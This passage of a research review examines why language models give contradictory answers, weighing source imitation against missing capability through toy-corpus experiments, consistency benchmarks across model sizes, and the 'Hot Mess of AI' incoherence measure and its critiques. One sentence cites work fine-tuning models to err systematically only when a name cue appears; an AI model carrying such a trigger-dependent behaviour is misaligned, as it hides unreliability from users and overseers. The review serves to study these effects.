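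Let ρ be the share of examples in which both facts are right. With a very large number of possible answers, a model that knows all the facts and also recognizes which kind of example it is reading reduces its average prediction error on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest, at one bit, when half of the examples are right. When 99% are right, it is only about 0.08 bits, but the models still learned to make the distinction.

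In a typical run, a one-layer model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps. At that point, it gave the right second answer whether or not the first answer was right. Its internal states didn't separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, it began to lower the probability of the right second answer when the first answer was wrong.

The model therefore started to answer the same question differently in different contexts after it had learned the answer, and it did so because it had learned more about its sources. Judged only by its outputs, it would still seem to lack the knowledge. The false answers in its training data were random, so when the context contained a wrong fact, the model spread its probability over many answers, much as it would if it had never learned the right one.

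Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. When the prompt began with two false sentences instead of two true ones, the right answer to a question about someone's language was about 4.6 times less likely. When the researchers shifted the model's internal state towards its average for true statements, the probability of the right answer tended to recover.

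Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real documents is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that didn't happen, such as a cancelled meeting, and an accurate article can report several such events.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Joshi and colleagues made the true and false readings equally complex, so they did not test what happens when one is simpler than the other. In the single-author preprint *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (2026), Krestnikov varied how predictable the wrong answers were.

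The training text consisted of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and the text gave no sign of who had written which. For example, the correct solution to 3(2x + 5) − 4x ends with 2x + 15. In the *random* version, the wrong solution contained an unpredictable error at some step and might end with 2x + 11. In the *consistent* version, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

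Krestnikov expected models to prefer the correct solutions in the random version because a correct rule is a compact way to predict many answers, while models have to memorize each error separately. A false rule that never varies is about as compact as the true one, so models should show no preference for the truth.

### Counting all the wrong answers

A common way to measure such a preference is to check whether the model gives a higher probability to a right solution than to a wrong one for the same problem. This overstates the preference when there are many possible mistakes. Suppose half the training answers to a problem are right and the other half are split evenly among five wrong answers. A model that simply copies these frequencies gives the right answer 50% and each wrong answer 10%, so it passes every comparison. It would still pass if it gave the right answer 20% and each wrong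 answer 16%, although it would then be wrong 80% of the time.

Krestnikov's own measure counts all the wrong answers together:

share = P(right answer) / (P(right answer) + total probability of all possible wrong answers)

He could list every possible wrong answer because a program had generated the errors. A model that can do the mathematics and copies the frequencies gets a share of exactly 50%, which is the *null*, the score that shows no preference.

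The table gives results for random errors, except in the last column, which gives shares for consistent errors. In a second set of training data, each problem appeared only once, with either a right or wrong solution. The pairwise figures are calculated from the shares and the published gaps between the two measures.

| Parameters | Right answer wins pairwise, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, random errors, each problem once | Share, consistent errors, each problem once |
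|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

When the training data included both a right and a wrong solution to each problem, models of every size strongly preferred the truth on the pairwise test. The right answer's share showed only a modest preference, and only at 86 million parameters. When the wrong solutions in the same kind of data followed a consistent false rule, the right answer's share was 43.5% to 48.8% at sizes up to 86 million. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, since models tend to give shorter text a higher probability. When the right and wrong solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

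A small model can have a very low share without preferring mistakes, because a model that hasn't learned arithmetic scatters its probability over many wrong answers. In a related multiplication test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct answers had a share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest model. Much of the rise from 18.6% to 59.0% is therefore probably due to growing competence.

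Krestnikov also had the models write their own solutions with greedy decoding. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Both groups had seen the same number of correct solutions. Random errors divide their probability among many alternatives, which can leave the right answer as the most likely one, so this result is not clear evidence of a preference for the truth either.

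### Mistakes the model can learn to predict

A consistent false rule differs from random errors in that the model can predict which wrong answer will appear, and each problem has only one such answer. Krestnikov tried to separate these two differences using multiplication problems and larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. He varied the method for choosing the wrong answers in the training data, but scored every model against the same list of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem, except for models trained on one fixed false rule.

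In one condition, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determined how much to add to the right answer, using a fixed table of ten amounts. If the table listed 5 for the digit 2, for example, the wrong answer to 12 × 7 would always be 89 instead of 84. Other conditions used the sum of two or three last digits to look up the amount, or a sum of all the numbers in the problem to choose from the full list.

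| How the data chose the wrong answer | Right answer's share at 474 million | Range across all sizes tested |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 54.5–56.8% |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 53.2–56.1% |
| From three digits | 48.8% | 47.6–48.8% |
| From two digits | 49.2% | 48.6–49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 43.1–44.7% |
| One fixed rule | 49.9% | 49.3–50.7% |

At 474 million parameters, making the wrong answer depend on a single digit lowered the right answer's share from about 5 points above the null to 7 points below it. Krestnikov concludes that the result depends on whether the model can predict the mistake, not on how complicated the false system is.

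The results for two and three digits complicate this. If a model has learned nothing about which of ten wrong answers to expect, the right answer should hold about 91% of the probability when compared with the chosen wrong answer alone. It held 92% for three digits and 89% for two, so the 474-million-parameter models had learned almost nothing about either choice. Yet their shares were near 49%. The conditions that scored about 55% drew on more varied wrong answers, which may explain part of the difference. Comparing one digit with two or three keeps the ten-entry table the same, and the share then moves by about 6 points instead of 12.

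A share of 43% also doesn't mean that the model had adopted the false system, because the right answer still held about 65% of the probability when compared with the false system's answer alone. Very roughly, the model gave 43% to the right answer, 24% to the false system's answer, and 33% to the other wrong answers on the list. That last third matches neither source and looks more like a lack of ability. Krestnikov acknowledges that the low share could reflect lower confidence in the right answer. The random and one-digit models also trained on different problems, so they may not have been equally good at multiplication.

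### Claims the author withdrew

Krestnikov withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of the preprint, that models preferred the truth more strongly as the false system became more complex. The claim rested on pairwise comparisons, in which models preferred the right answer 46.6% of the time with one false rule per type of problem and 88.3% with ten. But the right answer's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Adding rules had increased the number of possible wrong answers, so each comparison set the right answer against a less likely wrong one.

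He also withdrew two claims. One was that models prefer the false system when errors are consistent, but that apparent preference turned out to be an effect of length. The other was that models of every size prefer truth to random errors. One result from a separate series of multiplication tests still doesn't fit. The right answer had a 55.6% share against a single false rule at 86 million parameters, and a larger share in smaller models. So models do prefer the truth to some consistent false rules, and it is unclear what distinguishes those rules.

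### Scattered mistakes and a second voice

When answers are sampled, random errors can cause more contradictions than consistent errors. If the right answer has a 59% probability and five wrong answers share the rest equally, two samples will differ 62% of the time. If the right answer and a single wrong answer each have a 50% probability, two samples will differ only 50% of the time, even though the model no longer favors the right answer.

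If we sample many answers from the model and take the most common one, it will almost certainly be right when the mistakes are scattered, because the right answer is about seven times as common as any single wrong one. When the mistakes follow a consistent rule, the right and wrong answers are equally likely to come out on top, however many samples we take. The wrong answers then behave like those of a second speaker, and they persist even though the model has learned the right method as well as the wrong rule.

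Making models larger won't necessarily remove either kind of contradiction. A perfect predictor of Krestnikov's training text would give the right answer exactly 50% of the time, because half of the solutions are wrong. When the errors were random, the right answer's share also didn't keep rising between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters. More capable models may give the right answer more often than any single mistake, but training them to predict text that contains mistakes doesn't train them to stop reproducing mistakes altogether.

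How often a model follows the second source depends on how common that source is in the data. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. Greedy decoding would mostly hide a rare source, but sampling would occasionally reproduce it.

Krestnikov's models had no cue to which source was writing, so the experiment can't show whether one would separate the two systems. Joshi and colleagues' agents suggest that it would. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name Bob appeared in the prompt, so the models' contradictions depended on a visible speaker cue.

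### From toy corpora to web text

Real text differs from these corpora in ways that affect both explanations. Joshi and colleagues named the agent on every line, whereas a model trained on web text has to infer who wrote it. They also assumed that truthful agents agree on nearly everything, but real experts often disagree. Ravfogel and colleagues used random falsehoods, while people's mistakes tend to be plausible and similar to one another. In most of Krestnikov's tests, half of the solutions followed false rules, but few myths are as common as the corresponding truth.

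Popular misconceptions are probably closer to consistent errors than to random ones, since people who believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck all say it lasts seven years. If so, Krestnikov's results suggest that models would be more likely to retain such myths than arithmetic slips. He tried to test this on Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names, places and dates. When each name always had the same replacement, models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs. However, the false paragraphs were longer on average, and there were too few pairs of equal length to check whether this affected the result. For random replacements, he couldn't list all the possible false paragraphs and drew no conclusion.

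Models already trained on ordinary text do favour some sources over others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person's birthplace, university and other details differed between two styles of text, with five biographies in each style. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the social media version 61% of the time, and the well-spelled version a higher probability than the misspelled one 60% of the time. It favoured newspapers over novels even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles.

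Li and colleagues also created such a preference. They invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral biographies that mostly agreed with one group. The model then tended to favor that group's claims about other people too, although both groups' claims about those people had equal support. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) interprets a similar experiment in the same way, with the model learning to treat one source's label as a sign that the next statement is true.

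A real model may therefore resolve a conflict that Krestnikov's models couldn't, because it can use style and past agreement to judge which source to trust. But a preference of about 60% leaves the other version with substantial support. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models trained on similar text, and reached 77% at 6.9 billion parameters.

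## Consistency across model size and task difficulty

If larger models generally stick more closely to one source, as the Pythia models did with newspapers, they should contradict themselves less. The capability-deficit explanation predicts the same trend. OpenAI's newer models became more consistent about number sequences, but the larger GPT-3 models of 2021 gave fewer true answers about popular misconceptions than the smaller ones. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover many more model sizes and kinds of question.

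### Reworded questions

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question. The questions came from two datasets that test factual knowledge, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two that test mathematics, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks removed any that seemed to change the meaning. The models used greedy decoding, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement among a model's answers.

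The models included six sizes of Qwen 3, an open model family. The researchers classed answers to factual questions as right, wrong or not attempted, and answers to math problems as right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model's answers fell into more than one category.

| Qwen 3 parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.2 | 41.1 | 47.6 | 27.1 |
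| 1.7 billion | 47.2 | 39.2 | 31.7 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 43.1 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 14.6 |
| 8 billion | 35.6 | 31.4 | 20.8 | 9.1 |
| 14 billion | 38.5 | 26.0 | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| 32 billion | 35.5 | 25.8 | 16.5 | 12.3 |

On three of the four datasets, larger models changed category much less often, and most of the improvement came by 14 billion parameters. Turning on long written reasoning also improved accuracy and consistency on average, but a good deal of instability remained.

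The results on SimpleQA show a weakness in the measure. The smallest model looks very consistent because it got essentially none of the original questions right, and the measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. A model could name a different person under every wording and still get a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B scored even better, at 4.2%, but it declined to answer about 95% of the time.

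High accuracy also guarantees some consistency of this kind. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly under each of two wordings, it can be right under one and wrong under the other on at most 10% of them. Qwen 3's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.7% at the smallest size to 94.2% at the largest, so part of the fall in disagreement follows from the gain in accuracy alone.

Some of the inconsistency that remains in the best models may come from faulty rewordings of the questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o changed category on 15% and 16% of GSM8K questions, about the same as the largest Qwen model. When people checked roughly 1,250 pairs of questions, they agreed with the automatic checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. If each question has five rewordings and between 2% and 8% of them change the meaning, then 10% to 34% of questions have at least one faulty rewording. Faghih and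 colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged, but faulty rewordings could still explain why strong models seem to stop improving at around 15%.

The researchers also argue that models often encode an answer they fail to give, because at least one wording of the question produces it. Counting these answers as correct would add 30 percentage points to a model's accuracy in some cases. But guessing also raises accuracy when it is counted this way. A model with a 20% chance of guessing right under each wording would be right at least once across six wordings 74% of the time.

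Their attempt to recover this hidden knowledge gave mixed results. They had models reword SimpleQA questions before answering, and six of the seven models then gave more right answers, but several of them mainly answered more often. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

### Questions split into steps

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, compared direct questions with the same questions broken into steps. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, and its steps are to list the founding members, name their capitals and pick the northernmost. The researchers checked the steps by hand, so a model that gets every step right must also reach the right final answer.

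Nine models answered 1,433 such questions in three formats. The model answered the whole question at once, worked through a full list of steps in one reply, or answered each step in a separate conversation. Consistency here is the share of questions on which the direct answer matched the answer reached through steps.

Consistency rose with model size but stayed far from perfect. The models included three of the leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet consistency on MuSiQue, a difficult dataset, reached only 59.7%. When these leading models gave conflicting answers to the direct question and the full list of steps, both answers were wrong in 67% of cases. Missing knowledge would naturally explain two different wrong answers.

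GPT-5.1's results on MuSiQue support the same conclusion. It answered 53.9% of the direct questions correctly, and the list of steps reproduced about 84% of those right answers. Because overall consistency was at most 59.7%, the steps reproduced at most about 31% of its wrong answers. So the model usually repeated its right answers and changed its wrong ones, which were probably guesses. Some of its changes may be sampling noise, because the researchers couldn't set GPT-5.1's temperature to zero as they did for the other models.

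The formats also differ in difficulty. Answering one step at a time raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on one dataset from 31.7% to 61.0%, while the leading models gained little or got slightly worse. A mistake in an early step carries through to the end, whereas a model answering directly may reach the right answer by a shortcut. For these reasons, a model's two answers can differ even if it imitates the same speaker in both.

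### Consistent models that are often wrong

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the relationship between accuracy and consistency depends on model size. The researchers gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five others. On average, a model chose the same option under all six wordings for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the dataset.

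More accurate models were also more consistent among those with more than 15 billion parameters (correlation 0.79), but less consistent among smaller ones (correlation −0.51). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but say this doesn't explain why the models least likely to change their answers are also wrong most often.

Six of the small models, from different developers, probably account for much of the negative correlation. Their accuracy was almost the same on every dataset, between 22% and 27%, as would happen if each model always picked the same option number regardless of the question. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent without showing any ability. The researchers kept the options in the same order in every wording, so the test couldn't detect this behavior.

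A medical study, *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026), found a less extreme version of the same pattern. It tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 600 questions from three datasets, each asked in five styles. Gemma 2, the smallest model, was the most consistent on all three datasets. It was also the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions, at 33% to 43.5%. On 77 of 200 questions based on the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles.

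Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 inherited stable but mistaken habits from the larger model it learned from, though the study didn't test this. The results do show that size doesn't reliably predict consistency across model families, which also differ in training data and post-training.

One of the five styles cued a speaker by telling the model to answer as a practising physician. Its effect on accuracy was mixed, although Hariprasad reports that it consistently lowered accuracy. On the licensing questions, Phi-3 Mini dropped from 44.5% with the original wording to 26.5% as a physician, while Llama 3.2 barely changed. On questions about biomedical research, Llama 3.2 did better as a physician, at 65.0% compared with 59.5%.

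Formatting may also explain Phi-3 Mini's drop. Answers were limited to ten tokens, and 10.5% of the model's answers to the licensing questions contained no readable choice. If most of these came from the physician prompt, which produced only a fifth of the answers, they could account for the whole drop.

### Logical links between sentences

Larger models can also do worse on a consistency test because they know more. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests base models on pairs of linked sentences. If a model accepts "dog" as a continuation of "A golden retriever is a", it should also accept "mammal". Post-training can't explain the results because base models haven't had any.

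Let P₁ be the probability that the model accepts "dog" and P₂ the probability that it accepts "mammal". The researchers estimate both from next-token probabilities, which they scale up when many continuations are plausible. Treating the two as independent, the probability that the implication holds is

1 − P₁(1 − P₂)

A model passes if its score is above 0.75, the score it would get if both probabilities were 0.5. Gemma 3's pass rate fell from 79.7% at 270 million parameters to 45.2% at 12 billion. Llama 3's fell from 68.7% to 50.0% and Qwen 3's from 82.8% to 64.1%. A related test that added a third sentence, such as "Every dog is a mammal", showed a similar decline.

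A model can pass the test because it gives true sentences low scores. If it gives the "dog" sentence 0.2 and the "mammal" sentence 0.3, the formula yields 0.86 and the model passes. A more accurate model that gives them 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.55 and fails. Something like this seems to have happened with Gemma 3, where the smallest model usually rated the broad conclusion above the specific premise and the largest usually did the reverse.

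People also write that a golden retriever is a dog far more often than they write that it is a mammal. A model that predicts human text well should therefore favour "dog", even without imitating anyone who denies that dogs are mammals. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Asking each model whether both sentences are true would be a better test of whether it contradicts itself.

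The results of the negation test are harder to attribute to better knowledge. The test checks whether a model treats a word such as "dog" as plausible after exactly one of "is a" and "is not a". Models of every size passed on only about 16% to 23% of examples, and larger models did little better than small ones.

### The share of error that comes from inconsistency

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures what proportion of a model's error comes from variance across repeated answers to the same prompt. One way to calculate this for a multiple-choice question is to write each answer as a list, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other. Bias² is the squared distance from the model's average answer to the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to the model's average, and it equals the chance that two answers differ. The table shows this calculation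 for a question with four options.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60%, one wrong option 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Right 90%, one wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Each option 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |
| One wrong option 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |

The model in the second row contradicts itself 18% of the time, compared with 48% for the model in the first row, but its error-incoherence is higher. When all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same option, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy on that question, so it rises as the model improves.

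The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen 3, which were current reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA, repairing real software, and safety questionnaires. Their most robust finding was that, on every task, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions often take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared each model's attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the model's median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more coherent.

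These results are compatible with Faghih and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes answers more consistent, since reasoning may reduce both variance and bias, but bias more. The effect of reasoning also depends on the model. When Lunardi and colleagues asked models to write out their reasoning, consistency fell by about 7%, and many of the models couldn't reliably write it out.

Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on hard questions it stayed about the same or rose with model size.

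The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. All the training data came from one procedure, so imitating sources that disagree can't explain the variance. This was only a toy task, but the result shows that inconsistency can become a larger share of a network's error as the network grows.

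### Objections and a reply

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, mainly objects that the paper's "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, though it hardly ever errs. RobertM also argues that the abstract described the effect of model size selectively, since coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. For example, as Gemma 3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on four of five groups of questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest group.

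Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded that the accompanying blog post was hasty and partly sloppy. The team revised it to clarify that the measure describes only the make-up of a model's errors, not their number. He defended the paper itself, saying that two of its three experimental settings showed a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence and that the third was mixed. But those two settings appear to be the toy optimization task and a survey of experts' opinions about which systems behave coherently. The third is the only test of language models on ordinary questions, so it matters most for whether larger models contradict themselves.

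Another LessWrong critic questioned the comparison of long and short attempts at the same question. A model may be able to justify only one or two of the options in a short chain of reasoning, but make a plausible case for more of them in a long one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, not the model. The finding that longer attempts vary more would still stand, but its cause would be uncertain. Both the critic's explanation and the researchers' concern reasoning, and neither requires the model to switch between imitating different speakers.

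### Why size trends fit both explanations

Suppose a small model answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time and a larger one 90% of the time. Two answers from the small model then differ 42% of the time, and two from the larger one 18%. Both models might be imitating one knowledgeable speaker, with the larger one working out the answer more reliably. Or both might know the answer but sometimes imitate an expert, who is always right, and sometimes a believer in a myth, who is always wrong. If the small model imitates the expert 70% of the time and the larger one 90%, accuracy and consistency are exactly the same under both explanations. An experiment can distinguish them only by fixing the speaker.

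Post-training, or better inference of the speaker, could have produced that weight without any gain in knowledge. Apart from Richardson and colleagues' base models, nearly all the language models in these studies had been post-trained, and developers don't necessarily train every size the same way.

The variance in *The Hot Mess of AI* has the same ambiguity, because repeating an unchanged prompt measures only total disagreement. If the prompt doesn't determine who is speaking, the resampling floor includes changes of speaker as well as noise.

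Bias is also hard to interpret, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may not know the right one, or it may always imitate a speaker who is mistaken. Gemma 2's 77 repeated errors on the licensing questions are some evidence that it lacks the knowledge, since the physician prompt didn't correct them. But that single prompt may have failed to make the model imitate a competent physician.

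### What the studies would have had to vary

None of these studies varied model size, difficulty and speaker independently. The table lists changes that would have made each one more informative.

| Study | What it varied | What would help separate the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Model, wording, use of reasoning | Named speakers, and separate results for rewordings that changed the tone |
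| Madhwal and colleagues | Model, question format | Each format under several speakers, and repeated runs of GPT-5.1 |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Model, wording | Shuffled options, and base and post-trained versions of the same models |
| Hariprasad | Model, style of prompt | A layperson to compare with the physician, and more room to answer |
| Richardson and colleagues | Size of base model, linked sentences | Earlier text by careful and careless writers, and direct questions about truth |
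| *The Hot Mess of AI* | Model, task, difficulty, reasoning length | Repeated runs under each of several fixed speakers |

The most obvious analysis missing from Faghih and colleagues' work is a comparison of stylistic and neutral rewordings, which they could make with the answers they already have. Some of their rewordings deliberately changed a question's style, and a casual question may suggest a different sort of conversation from a formal one. If stylistic rewordings changed answers more than neutral ones did, even on questions the model otherwise always got right, that would give the speaker view some support.

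A fuller experiment would test several sizes of one model family, in both base and post-trained versions, by repeatedly asking easy and hard questions while the model imitates each speaker. If larger models are more consistent mainly because they are more capable, answers given as the same speaker should contradict each other less as size increases. If size mainly helps the model infer who is speaking, contradictions should fall when the prompt only hints at the speaker but change little when it names one. If post-training is responsible, post-trained models should be more consistent than base models of the same size when no speaker is given, and much of that advantage should disappear when the prompt names a speaker for both to imitate.
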